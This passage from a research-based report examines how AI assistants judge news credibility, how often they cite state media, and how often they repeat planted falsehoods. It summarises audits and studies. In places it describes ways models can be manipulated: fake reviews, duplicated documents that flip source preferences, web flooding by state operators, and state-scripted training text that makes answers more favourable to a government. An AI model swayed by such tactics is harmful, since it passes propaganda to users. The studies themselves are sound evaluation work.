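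Critics reply that raters have political views of their own. American conservatives have called the list a blacklist of right-wing outlets, and the editors have deprecated many of them, including the Daily Caller and Newsmax. In 2024, after two months of discussion among 120 editors, Wikipedia rated the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, as generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, while still accepting it as a source on hate groups in the United States. The league called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimize it, and more than 40 Jewish organizations objected.

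Defenders of Wikipedia's source list can point out that its editors have also deprecated Occupy Democrats, the left-wing Grayzone and Radio y Televisión Martí, which the American government runs for audiences in Cuba. A handful of examples on each side isn't enough to show whether the list is politically biased. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand provided more helpful evidence by asking ordinary Americans to rate news sources. People's ratings followed their politics, but the combined ratings of Democrats and Republicans correlated strongly with those of experts. If the experts were just Democrats marking down Republican outlets, the Republicans in the sample should have pulled the combined ratings away from the experts' ratings.

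Averaging Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of outlets addresses party bias better than national bias, because both groups may share the same view of a Chinese newspaper and the average wouldn't reveal it. Wikipedia's language editions disagree along national lines. The Persian edition, for example, relies heavily on Iranian state outlets that the English edition deprecates. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) uses Media Bias/Fact Check to measure how AI models that read images respond to news brands, but calls it "contested and Anglophone-centric". So in a dispute between two foreign states, an English-language rating shows how an outlet looks to English-speaking professionals, which is useful, but an assistant shouldn't treat it as a neutral verdict.

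### How well models rate outlets

Training text influences how models rate outlets. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) gave models only a site's web domain and asked for a credibility rating from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model had no information about the site. The latest version of the study (2025) covers 7,523 sites and nine models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro from Google, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1.

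The models agreed with one another much more than with the experts. The average rank correlation was 0.79 between two models and 0.50 between a model and the merged expert ratings. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarize descriptions of each outlet in their training text, and that companies train on much the same text. If so, a second model's rating adds little information, and someone could raise an outlet's rating by filling the web with fake reviews of it.

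Larger models declined to rate obscure sites more often than smaller ones did. Some ratings were based on mistaken identity. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, which belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. A model could presumably also confuse the Sarn Basin Institute with a similarly named university department.

Seven of the nine models also had a statistically significant left lean. Compared with the experts, they rated sites that Democrats share more generously than sites that Republicans share. The measure treats the experts' ratings as neutral, so it leaves out any lean the experts themselves have. Telling a model to answer as a Republican always moved its ratings to the right. Models told to answer as an Independent came closer to the experts' ratings than models given no political identity.

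A correlation of 0.50 with expert ratings helps tell Reuters from Infowars but is not much use for finer distinctions. Progress looks slow, since the much older GPT-3.5 also scored 0.50 when Yang and Menczer gave it the same task.

### Whether models use what they know

An assistant has to decide what to believe when an outlet makes a claim, but it seldom has to grade the outlet itself. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested how models make this decision in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. Then they told it that a named news site had given a particular answer, asked the question again, and recorded how far the model's answer had moved. The site's supposed answer was the true one multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 132 sites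 were real and varied separately in reliability and popularity.

The study ran to almost 670,000 trials on 13 models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, smaller "mini" versions of the last three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, Mixtral 8x7B, and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The researchers wanted to measure source discernment, which means changing one's belief more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. They defined it as

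source discernment = rank correlation between |second answer − first answer| and the site's reliability

A model that ignores reliability scores 0. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 0.06, and GPT-5 scored 0.03. In comparisons that held the question and the size of the error fixed, the models moved further for the more reliable site 51% or 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Popularity had about twice the effect of reliability, but both effects were tiny, with correlations of 0.07 and 0.03.

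In almost half of the trials, the models didn't change their answer at all, often because it was right. A model that keeps a correct answer will show no sensitivity to any source, so we shouldn't expect a score near 1. But a much higher score was possible. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each site before answering again, the size of the change in a model's answer had a correlation of 0.46 with its own rating of the site.

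The models' ratings of the sites correlated with the experts' at 0.41, so they are a fair guide to which sites are good, but the models barely use this information unprompted. Asking for a rating first raised source discernment from about 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the problem remains because the ratings are rough and the models follow them only loosely.

Other prompts had mixed effects. Asking a model to check its original answer before changing it made it abandon fewer correct answers. Step-by-step reasoning helped it favour claims that were nearer the truth. Telling models to combine the old answer with the new claim in proportion to the source's reliability, which resembles the textbook method, improved source discernment but made them give up correct answers too readily.

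The test used secondhand evidence, since a user told the model what a site had said. Ashkinaze and colleagues also presented the claim as a search result to GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, and the scores hardly changed. The restriction to numbers is a more important limitation, because a model might discount a fringe site's account of a massacre more than its figure for teachers per pupil.

### Source types and repetition

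Models respond more visibly when the two sources are of different kinds. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented government agencies (such as the "Civil Registry of" a fictional place), newspapers, private individuals and social media users, so that nothing a model had read about real outlets could interfere. These sources disagreed about invented people, buildings and companies, in 7,440 pairs of conflicting but equally plausible facts. The study tested 13 open models that anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

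For each pair, a model saw two small tables that disagreed on one fact and had to choose between answers A and B. The researchers read off the probability it gave to A, first without sources and then with them:

source preference = P(A, with sources shown) − P(A, without sources)

Suppose a model shown no sources assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two birth years for a woman, 1961 and 1964. If its probability for 1961 rises to 0.65 when that year is attributed to a civil registry and 1964 to a social media user, its preference for the registry is 0.15. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any bias toward 1961 itself, and showing every pair in both orders guards against a bias toward whichever table comes first.

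The 13 models' combined rankings placed governments first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both governments and newspapers to both individuals and social media users. All 13 tended to prefer newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. When the researchers let the models reply that the question couldn't be answered, most seldom did, even though the two tables they were given were equally plausible.

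This is consistent with the near-zero scores that Ashkinaze and colleagues found. A name like "Civil Registry" shows what kind of source it is, but telling a good news site from a bad one takes stored knowledge about each site. A model can therefore be good at recognizing types of source and still be poor at judging news sites. This is a problem when summarizing advocacy, because a lobby group can call itself an institute, a centre or an observatory.

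The preferences were also easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues presented conflicting claims from a government agency and a social media user, then showed the user's table twice. All 13 models favoured the user. The repetition moved their preference by an average of 30 percentage points, although nobody new had vouched for the claim. Two different users with a table each moved it by 34 points, but the same two users sharing a single table moved it by only 6. The models responded mainly to the number of copies, when they should have considered how many people supported the claim.

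A model like these might therefore count the three copies of the dam article as nearly three reports. Telling the models to judge credibility and disregard repetition helped but usually didn't restore the original order. Retraining worked better. With a small Gemma model, extra training plus a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%. Removing duplicates before the model reads them would be simpler, but real copies come with new headlines and light rewriting, and two articles that agree may be independent reports.

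### Bad sources among the search results

In the *Whose Facts Win?* experiments, the models saw bare tables. Real documents also have a style, which should make a bad source easier to spot. In *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), short for Synthetic Media Literacy Test, models read documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters, written in the style of an encyclopedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit, 4chan, fan fiction or an anonymous rant. Each document had a matching web address, and the models were told to discard untrustworthy sources.

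The table gives failure rates for three tasks in which the unreliable source was a 4chan-style document. In the first task, it was the only relevant document, and the right response was "I don't know". In the second, it gave a different number from a *New York Times*-style article. In the third, the model had to write a factual summary from the two documents, and failed if it included anything from the 4chan-style one.

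| Model | Only the bad source | Contradiction | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 24.2% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 13.0% | 31.2% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 4.2% | 29.8% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 3.0% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 6.7% | 4.7% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always followed the newspaper when the documents disagreed. But it included material from 4chan in more than half of its summaries, and material from Reddit in 87% of them when Reddit replaced 4chan. A contradiction seems to prompt the model to compare the sources' reliability, and without one it tends to use whatever it is given. This is a problem for summaries of advocacy, because a skilled advocate mostly adds claims that nobody else has contradicted.

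The first column matters for data voids, questions for which search finds few or no good sources. If the only page about a skirmish near Keth is an anonymous rant, most of these models would probably repeat its claims.

Ahdritz and Kleiman found that all the models could identify the better sources when asked directly. In a separate test with real news articles, Gemini 2.5 Pro described Reuters as more trustworthy than an unknown site but declined to choose between them. In another case, it noted early in its reasoning that a fan fiction story was not a factual source, but its summary mentioned a grant programme that existed only in the story.

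The summary task is a little too strict as a guide to geopolitics, since it apparently counts any use of the bad document as a failure. A summary about Keth could reasonably say "An anonymous post claims that the garrison has fled." The models also sometimes suspected that the material was made up, which may have changed how they handled it.

The newest model in these experiments is GPT-5, released in August 2025. Current assistants probably handle contradictions well, because models that reason at length before answering did far better on them in the SMeL Test. However, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that larger and newer models were better at recognizing true claims but no better at using a source's reliability. An assistant could therefore remain about as likely to accept false claims it can't check, even as it improves on those it can.

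### When the government is a party

Ranking governments first is sensible for most of the questions Schuster and colleagues asked. A civil registry holds records of when people were born, and its clerks gain nothing by entering the wrong year. If a social media user disagrees with the registry about a birth date, the registry is more likely to be right.

Suppose that Dorrin's water ministry puts the fall in the Sarn at 40%, Ulvania's puts it at 10%, and a hydrologist posts photographs of the gauges that imply 25%. A model that ranks sources by type cannot choose between the ministries, and it ranks the hydrologist below both. If Ulvania's ministry stays silent, the model will favor Dorrin's 40%. Yet the hydrologist is the only one of the three without a stake in the answer. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that no perfect ranking of sources exists apart from context, and that lobbyists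 can capture institutions.

A ministry at war often knows as much as the registry but is less candid. Dorrin's army knows better than anyone how many of its soldiers died at Keth, but few people have more reason to distort the number. The type of source is therefore a poor guide by itself, and an assistant needs to ask whether the government making a claim gains if readers believe it. The answer can differ within one press release, if one sentence admits a defeat and the next announces a victory.

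Even civil records can contain disputed claims. If Ulvania takes Keth and reissues its birth certificates, the registry will list thousands of people as born in "Keth, Ulvania". The birth dates are probably still right, but the country is a territorial claim. A summary that copies it from the most official source available will favor Ulvania, even though nobody decided that it should.

It would be a mistake to discount every government involved in a dispute, because any state could then discredit its neighbour's records by starting one. Ulvania could declare a village contested, and assistants would soon treat Dorrin's century-old land register as propaganda. Assistants can partly guard against this by checking when a record was made. Dorrin's readings of the Sarn from before anyone had planned a dam are still good evidence, because nobody in the water ministry had a reason to distort them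 at the time.

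## State media in assistants' answers

When Dorrin's water ministry publishes a figure for the Sarn, the source is clear. When Dorrin's state news agency prints the same figure in a news story, with a headline and a reporter's byline, a reader or a language model may mistake it for independent reporting. Researchers have found that assistants cite such outlets in anywhere from 18% to 57% of answers. The range is wide partly because researchers disagree about which outlets count as state media.

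### Which outlets belong to a state

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, divides the channels that states use into official, state-controlled and state-linked ones. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) defines each type. A government runs an official channel in its own name, as Dorrin's embassy runs its website. A state-controlled news outlet, such as the Russian broadcaster RT, gets its money, management and editorial line from state-appointed bodies or the ruling party. A state-linked outlet works under a state's oversight but hides the connection, so investigators have to establish it from indirect evidence.

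State-linked outlets can look like small independent ones. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) gives the example of AmigoNews.net, an English-language site that Microsoft's Copilot cited as a source for a false story about Taiwan. According to Viginum, the French government's agency against foreign interference, employees of Chinese state media run AmigoNews.net and 12 other fake news sites.

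None of the EEAS categories covers a public broadcaster that takes public money but makes its own editorial decisions. State Media Monitor's *The State Media Matrix* describes three tests for telling such a broadcaster from a state-controlled outlet: whether direct state support makes up at least half the budget, whether the government owns most of the outlet or chooses most of its board on political grounds, and whether the journalists can decide for themselves what to cover. The third is the hardest to assess, but it matters most because a government can control outlets it doesn't own. Hungary's government, for example, reportedly controlled nearly 500 outlets through a foundation.

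Few state and public media outlets are editorially independent. State Media Monitor's *Global Study* of November 2026 finds that governments, ruling parties or their allies control 83.8% of the 588 state and public media entries it lists. In the previous year's edition, only 19 outlets met the strictest standard, independent public media (Media and Journalism Research Center, *Global Findings of State Media Monitor 2025 Published*, 2025).

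Anadolu Agency, Turkey's national news agency, is fairly easy to classify. State Media Monitor's *Anadolu Agency* lists it as state-controlled because the state provides most of its money, controls its management and directs its editorial line. The Turkish constitution guarantees the agency's autonomy and impartiality, but a legal guarantee is weak evidence of independence if nobody enforces it.

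The BBC World Service is also a fairly easy case. The British government pays roughly a third of its costs and has a say in which languages it broadcasts in, but the BBC decides what to report. In 2003 the BBC reported that the government had exaggerated its evidence about Iraqi weapons. Whatever the story's faults, a state-controlled outlet would hardly have run it.

Voice of America is harder to classify. The American government funds it and the president picks the head of its parent agency, but a law forbids officials from interfering with its journalism. It resembles one of the intermediate categories in State Media Monitor (2025), which covers outlets that a state funds and manages without direct editorial interference and whose independence "remains fragile". In March 2025 the Trump administration put almost all of Voice of America's staff on leave, and most of its broadcasts stopped.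 Any label for it therefore needs a date, and an article from 2015 may deserve more trust than one published after March 2025.

Al Jazeera is the hardest to classify. State Media Monitor's *Al Jazeera Media Network (AJMN)* classes the Qatari network as state-controlled. The network publishes no detailed accounts, but outside estimates put the state's share of its funding above 90%. Its chairman and director general are members of Qatar's ruling family. Al Jazeera says that it is editorially independent and that the government neither owns nor controls it. Its English service has often won praise for field reporting and investigations, but Qatar's own politics and ruling family are effectively off limits. A 2021 academic study found that the Arabic channel follows unwritten guidelines that suit the government, while the English channel wrote its own guidelines to protect its independence.

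A single label doesn't help much with a network like Al Jazeera, and an assistant would do better to consider what Qatar gains from a particular story. The network's report on a battle in eastern Ukraine has little to do with Qatar, but its account of how well Qatar mediated between Israel and Hamas calls for as much caution as a victory announcement from Dorrin's agency.

### How often assistants cite state outlets

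For the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, Maristany de las Casas audited 300 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek to 15 questions about Russia's war in Ukraine, asked in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. The questions covered NATO, peace talks, military recruitment, refugees and war crimes. Each topic had a neutral question, a biased one that took a view for granted, and a "malicious" one that demanded material to support a fixed opinion. On refugees, for instance, the neutral question was how European states support them, and the malicious one was a request for sources about refugees plotting terrorist attacks.

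Almost 18% of the answers cited a Russian source that was official, state-controlled or state-linked. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. Each of these three rates is based on 100 answers to only five questions, so different questions might have given a different pattern. The results for single chatbots are even less reliable because they are based on fewer answers. Grok cited Russian state sources in 40% of its answers on military recruitment, or six of 15.

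The chatbots also reacted differently to slanted wording. ChatGPT gave nearly three times as many Russian sources for malicious questions as for neutral ones, while Grok gave about the same number for each type. Gemini gave the fewest Russian sources and sometimes refused to answer a slanted question. The language of the question made little difference.

*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, reports a much higher rate. State-aligned propaganda, as FDD defines it, appeared in 57% of answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Between 1 October and 12 November 2025, FDD's researchers put about 180 questions to the three assistants on the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tension between China and Taiwan. Some questions were neutral and others were slanted towards one side or the other, and all ended with "Cite your sources."

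FDD defines state-aligned sources very broadly. Its list includes Xinhua and RT's sister outlet Sputnik, but also Kremlin.ru, the websites of Chinese embassies and the Chinese constitution. One of its neutral questions was "What are Russia's stated justifications for the invasion?" and another was about China's position on the war. An assistant that answered the first by linking to a speech on Kremlin.ru would have chosen the best possible source, but FDD would have counted the link as propaganda.

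The classification of Al Jazeera matters even more, because FDD reports that the chatbots sent users there 52% of the time. Anyone who thinks the network's war reporting is mostly independent would arrive at a much lower total. FDD also describes the 57% as propaganda that serves America's adversaries, but the list includes outlets from Turkey, a NATO member, and from Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Kuwait and Singapore. It includes no outlet belonging to the government of Israel, Ukraine, Taiwan or the United States, although Congress.gov was the second most cited source in the study.

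FDD argues for hawkish policies towards Iran, Russia and China, and its memo is advocacy. In it, FDD urges AI companies to rank state-aligned media lower in their results and the American government to write citation standards into its contracts. A high count of propaganda helps that case. But FDD published its questions, source list and data, so a reader who objects to the list can remove Al Jazeera or the embassies and recount. Some of the narrower results don't depend on the disputed cases. For example, Pravda, a network of sites that recycles Russian state news, or the Russian agency TASS appeared in answers to 20% of the neutral questions on Ukraine.

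FDD suggests that assistants cite state media so often because it is free to read. Many independent newspapers charge for access or block the programs that AI companies use to fetch pages. FDD cites a study by the public relations firm BuzzStream in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their articles. The explanation is plausible, but FDD didn't test it, for example by checking whether assistants cite state media less on topics where more of the independent coverage is free.

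How often state media appear in answers also depends on how the assistant is accessed. FDD repeated its questions through developer interfaces, which let software send questions to the models. Al Jazeera then appeared in answers to 45% of the questions on Gaza, compared with 70% in the ordinary chat windows, and Anadolu's citations for the neutral ones fell from 14 to 2. FDD couldn't explain the difference. Many researchers collect answers through developer interfaces because it is quicker, so their results may not match what ordinary users see.

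### How often assistants repeat false claims

Lin and Blachez, who work for the ratings company NewsGuard, tested whether 11 chatbots repeat falsehoods in English and Mandarin. They chose ten false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China accounts, five about Taiwan and five aimed at the West. For each claim, they asked one neutral question about whether it was true and one question that assumed it was. They also used a prompt that imitated someone trying to produce disinformation, but left it out of the main results.

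The chatbots repeated the false claim in 24% of their English answers and 33% of their Mandarin ones. When asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed an online petition to impeach their president, the assistant from the French company Mistral found no credible evidence. When asked in Mandarin, it said yes and cited Xinhua.

The chatbots gave false answers 35% of the time on claims about Taiwan and 20% of the time on claims about the West. Lin and Blachez think this is because few foreign journalists cover local news in Taiwan, so most of the search results come from Chinese state media. The chatbots did worse in Mandarin overall, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did slightly worse in English. Comparisons between chatbots also rest on small numbers. Meta AI, for example, gave two false answers in English (10%) and five in Mandarin (25%).

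They also searched the answers for stock phrases of Chinese officials, such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", and found them in 7% of the English answers and 18% of the Mandarin ones. This result is harder to interpret, because an answer that explains Beijing's position fairly might well quote such a phrase, and counting phrases doesn't separate quoting from agreeing.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, reaches a more positive conclusion. The American broadcaster worked with NewsGuard, which supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading one for each narrative, and in July they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude all 30. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which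 Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots said the premise was wrong.

The chatbots debunked the false narratives about three-quarters of the time, by a fairly strict standard. NPR required an answer to challenge the claim at the beginning, analyse the claim or its sources correctly somewhere, and reach the right conclusion. Answers that did only some of these were called muddled and counted as failures, so an answer that repeated the claim and didn't question it until the sixth paragraph failed.

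NPR also compared the chatbots with Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex. This time it counted an answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the false narrative at all. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries still debunked most of the narratives, but Bing's didn't. The AI tools cited state media at about the same rate as the search engines, which suggests that the chatbots' advantage came from how they used their sources.

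Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. The second point does limit what the results show, since NPR measured what happens when someone asks about a false story, not how often people ask. The objection about context is weaker, because a reader who asks whether something happened and sees a yes at the top may not read on. The test may even have overstated the chatbots' accuracy, since NewsGuard had already investigated all 15 narratives, and any published debunking would have given the chatbots something to find.

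NewsGuard sells ratings and data on false claims to AI companies, so it gains if people think chatbots need help. This interest is a reason for some caution about its choice of claims in both audits, but it also makes the good result in the joint test with NPR a little more believable.

### Why the figures differ

| Audit | Questions | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maristany de las Casas | 15 on Ukraine, in five European languages, to four chatbots | A link to a Russian state source | 18% |
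| FDD | About 180 on three conflicts, in English, to three chatbots | A link to any source on FDD's list | 57% |
| Lin and Blachez | 20 on false claims, in English and Mandarin, to 11 chatbots | An answer that repeats the false claim | 24% in English, 33% in Mandarin |
| NPR | 30 on false narratives, in English, to six chatbots | An answer that doesn't clearly debunk the narrative | About 25% |

An assistant can cite an outlet without endorsing it. Suppose an assistant writes "Dorrin's state agency says that the garrison still holds Keth, but satellite photographs show Ulvanian troops in the main square" and links to the agency. Maristany de las Casas and FDD would count that link, while NewsGuard and NPR would be satisfied with the answer. If the assistant had simply written "the garrison still holds Keth", with no link, Maristany de las Casas and FDD would have had nothing to count, but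 NewsGuard and NPR would have objected to the answer.

In FDD's example, ChatGPT said that Israel controlled more than 50% of Gaza and linked to an Al Jazeera article whose headline put 70% of it in "no-go zones". Both figures could be right, because a no-go zone isn't the same as an area under military control. FDD treats the figures as a factual conflict that undermines the citation, but the answer's fault is that it doesn't explain the difference.

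The auditors disagree about what a neutral question is. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue classed a question about whether Ukraine is struggling to find soldiers "to defend against Russian aggression" as neutral, while FDD classed a question containing the words "Russian aggression" as slanted towards Ukraine. The dates also matter, because both citation audits collected their answers in 2025, months before the audits of false claims, and ChatGPT changed versions partway through FDD's. The English results from NewsGuard and NPR, both from July 2026, are similar.

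When someone asks an assistant in English about a false story a state has planted, roughly a quarter of the answers repeat it or don't clearly reject it. That is a better estimate of the danger of assistants spreading propaganda than the 57%, which doesn't mean that they do so in more than half of their answers about wars.

### State media in the training data

An audit of links misses whatever a model learned in training. If a model repeats a ministry's version of events from memory, the user has no link or outlet name to check. Waight and colleagues investigated this in six connected studies, five of them about China. They first measured how much Chinese web text overlapped with articles that the state had scripted or curated. The rate was 1.64% overall and close to that for documents about football or the weather, but it ranged from about 3% to 24% among documents that mention political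 leaders and institutions. The dataset contained about 41 times as many matched documents as pages from Chinese Wikipedia.

That dataset is public, but nobody outside the companies knows exactly what commercial models train on. Waight and colleagues therefore tested whether several GPT and Claude models had memorized the state's text. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of that text, gave the models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models could finish them. The models came close to the exact wording for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the models were trained on the state's wording, or copies of it, but it doesn't show that the text changed the views they express.

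The researchers further trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta whose original training included very little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: state-scripted news, other news from state-controlled media on similar subjects and dates, or ordinary web text. After each stage, they trained the model in the same way to answer questions, then asked it about China's leaders and institutions.

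All three sets made the model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, and the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on ordinary web text answered yes, while the model trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

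This is the only one of the six studies in which researchers changed the training data and saw the answers change, so it is the best evidence about cause. The comparison with other state-controlled news also shows that training on Chinese-language text about Chinese politics doesn't fully explain the effect. But the model was trained on the scripted articles last, and later training text tends to have more influence. The effect might be smaller if a company mixed the same articles into trillions of other words.

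Commercial models show the pattern we would expect if state media text did affect their answers. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers into a single language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which language each question had been asked in, picked the more favourable answer. For questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so the model wasn't simply more favourable in Chinese on every topic. Real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party gave similar results with several GPT and Claude models, although another model judged those answers.

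A difference between a model's answers in two languages may have causes other than state media. Chinese people who write online without any instruction from the state may write more favorably about their government than foreigners do, and censorship removes many critical posts. A model would learn that attitude even if its training data contained no scripted articles.

The last study looked beyond China and covered 37 countries, each with at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, so that one government has most of the influence over what people publish in that language. The researchers asked two GPT and two Claude models about each country's government, leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its national language favoured its government compared with the answers in English. In the freest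 countries, the answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or more critical. The pattern held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for the comparison.

The 37-country result is a correlation, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge, and countries without a free press differ from the others in many other ways. The result also doesn't show which answer is right. If a model praises Uzbekistan's government more in Uzbek than in English, the Uzbek answer may be too favorable or the English one too harsh. The case for an effect on commercial models is still fairly strong, because the training experiment demonstrates a mechanism and the other studies find the patterns it would produce. The decisive test would be to train a commercial model with and without the state's text, which only the companies could do.

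The main tests used models from 2023 to early 2025. When the researchers published in 2026, they repeated the memory test and both language comparisons on the newest models and got the same results. The language effect also fits the citation audits. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found little difference between five European languages, all of which have plenty of independent journalism about Ukraine, whereas NewsGuard found a clear gap in Mandarin. A user who reads two languages can ask a question in both and compare the answers, though matching answers could still share a mistake.

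### Should assistants leave state outlets out?

In March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU banned the distribution of RT and Sputnik on television and online. The ban predates ChatGPT, and it isn't clear what it requires of an assistant that links to an RT article or paraphrases one. In an audit, Maristany de las Casas asks the European Commission to settle this and recommends that AI companies blacklist Russian state sources, or else label them and explain who owns them. FDD wants companies to rank state-aligned outlets lower, especially where independent sources exist, and to label any that remain.

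There are good reasons to exclude state-aligned outlets. A link to RT between links to Reuters and the United Nations makes RT look like a respectable source. Assistants also can't be relied on to identify these outlets. When FDD gave Claude its list of cited outlets and asked which were state-aligned, Claude missed Iran's Press TV and added a Cuban agency that wasn't on the list. NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a false narrative than in those that debunked one. The sources may have caused the failures, but both problems may also arise on subjects where there is little else to cite.

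Exclusion would also make propaganda less rewarding, since there would be less point in building sites that assistants never used. EEAS (2026) recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025, involving about 10,500 websites and social media channels. In the foreword, Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, writes that some operators flood the internet with falsehoods to influence language models. How well this works is uncertain, though, since only two of the links in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit came from the Pravda network.

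A blacklist works best against well-known outlets, because other sites repost RT's articles and a state-linked outlet is listed only after somebody exposes it. Even with specialist staff, the EEAS attributed only 35% of its incidents to Russia or China. Mistral told NewsGuard that its assistant relies on vetted websites and blacklists untrustworthy ones, but that assistant cited Xinhua for the petition.

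The main objection to excluding state media is that it removes evidence. Nobody can explain Russia's stated reasons for the invasion without using what Russian officials said, and a transcript on Kremlin.ru is better evidence of that than a journalist's paraphrase. State outlets also sometimes admit things that hurt their own side, and an assistant that excludes them will miss these admissions, which are among the most believable reports they publish.

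The choice of which outlets to list can also distort an assistant's coverage of a war. During the war in Gaza, Israel kept foreign journalists from entering on their own. Al Jazeera had reporters there, and says that Israel killed at least ten of its journalists. An assistant that followed FDD's list strictly would lose much of the reporting from inside Gaza but keep the Israeli government's statements, since no Israeli source is on the list. Russia blocked the BBC's website in 2022, and the developer of a Russian assistant could defend leaving the BBC out with the same argument about hostile state media.

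The EEAS's categories suggest a more workable policy than a blanket ban. Official channels are good evidence of what a government says, but weak evidence that its claims are true when it benefits from them. State-controlled outlets can also show what a government says, and they do some ordinary reporting, so an assistant can use them if it names them and doesn't rely on them alone for a disputed fact that matters to their government. State-linked sites are the least useful sources because they hide the connection, so they aren't reliable evidence even of the government's official position. An assistant can leave them out unless the user is asking about the site or the story it spread.

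Where the law forbids a link to RT, a company has to obey it, and can usually describe Russia's position from official statements or other outlets' reports. Elsewhere, a total ban on state-controlled outlets excludes useful information, even on subjects unrelated to a war. If Dorrin's state agency publishes the only report of a flood near Keth, and Dorrin has no reason to invent one, an assistant that discards the report leaves people near the river without a warning.

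## Authorship and the author's interest

Two people who write for Dorrin's state agency can differ greatly in credibility. One may be a hydrologist who reads the river gauges every week, and the other a press officer who has never seen them. Both publish under the agency's name, so a reader has to know something about each author to judge how much to believe them.

### What a byline can reveal

A byline and short biography may reveal an author's expertise, access to the facts, interest in the outcome, and membership in a group, such as a nationality. A phrase like "a Dorrin water official" hints at all four. Each is relevant in a different way to whether a claim is true, and nationality is barely relevant.

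Expertise improves an author's likelihood ratio because a hydrologist is less likely than a novelist to mistake an ordinary dry spell for the effect of a dam. This benefit is limited to the author's field, so the hydrologist's opinion on sanctions may be no better than the novelist's. Access to the evidence matters separately from expertise. A farmer who has read the gauge can report the water level correctly without knowing any hydrology, but even an excellent hydrologist has to guess if Dorrin won't let her see the readings.

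A claim is weaker evidence when it helps the author and stronger evidence when it is an admission that hurts him. *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025) bases credibility on a speaker's competence and motivation, and divides motivation into intentions and incentives. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which people found scientific work less credible after learning that it was privately funded.

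Nationality can change the ratio only through expertise, access or interest. A citizen of Dorrin is more likely than a foreigner to have seen the Sarn, to want Dorrin to win and to fear Dorrin's police. But a reader who already knows these things about a particular author learns almost nothing more from his passport:

P(author makes the claim | its truth, expertise, access, interest, nationality) ≈ P(author makes the claim | its truth, expertise, access, interest)

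An author's nationality is weak evidence of his views, though it is often all that readers have. If most commentators from Dorrin repeat their government's line, that is some evidence that a stranger from Dorrin will too. Nationality is even weaker evidence once the byline gives an employer or a place of residence. It is most misleading about people who disagree with their government, and they may have the most to tell.

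### A dissident, an exile, a diplomat and a general

Suppose a journalist living in Dorrin's capital writes that Dorrin's own farms wasted the water. Anyone who judged him by nationality would expect him to defend Dorrin. He probably believes what he wrote, since he could go to prison for it and people seldom risk prison for something they think is false. How likely he is to be right depends on what he has access to, such as the farms' water records. He also has an interest, since a dissident may blame the government for a bad harvest whatever the records show.

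Models may judge a whistleblower's motives too generously. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) found that models attribute kinder motives to a whistleblower than people do, and see less self-interest. But people may be too cynical, so the gap alone doesn't show which judgment is right.

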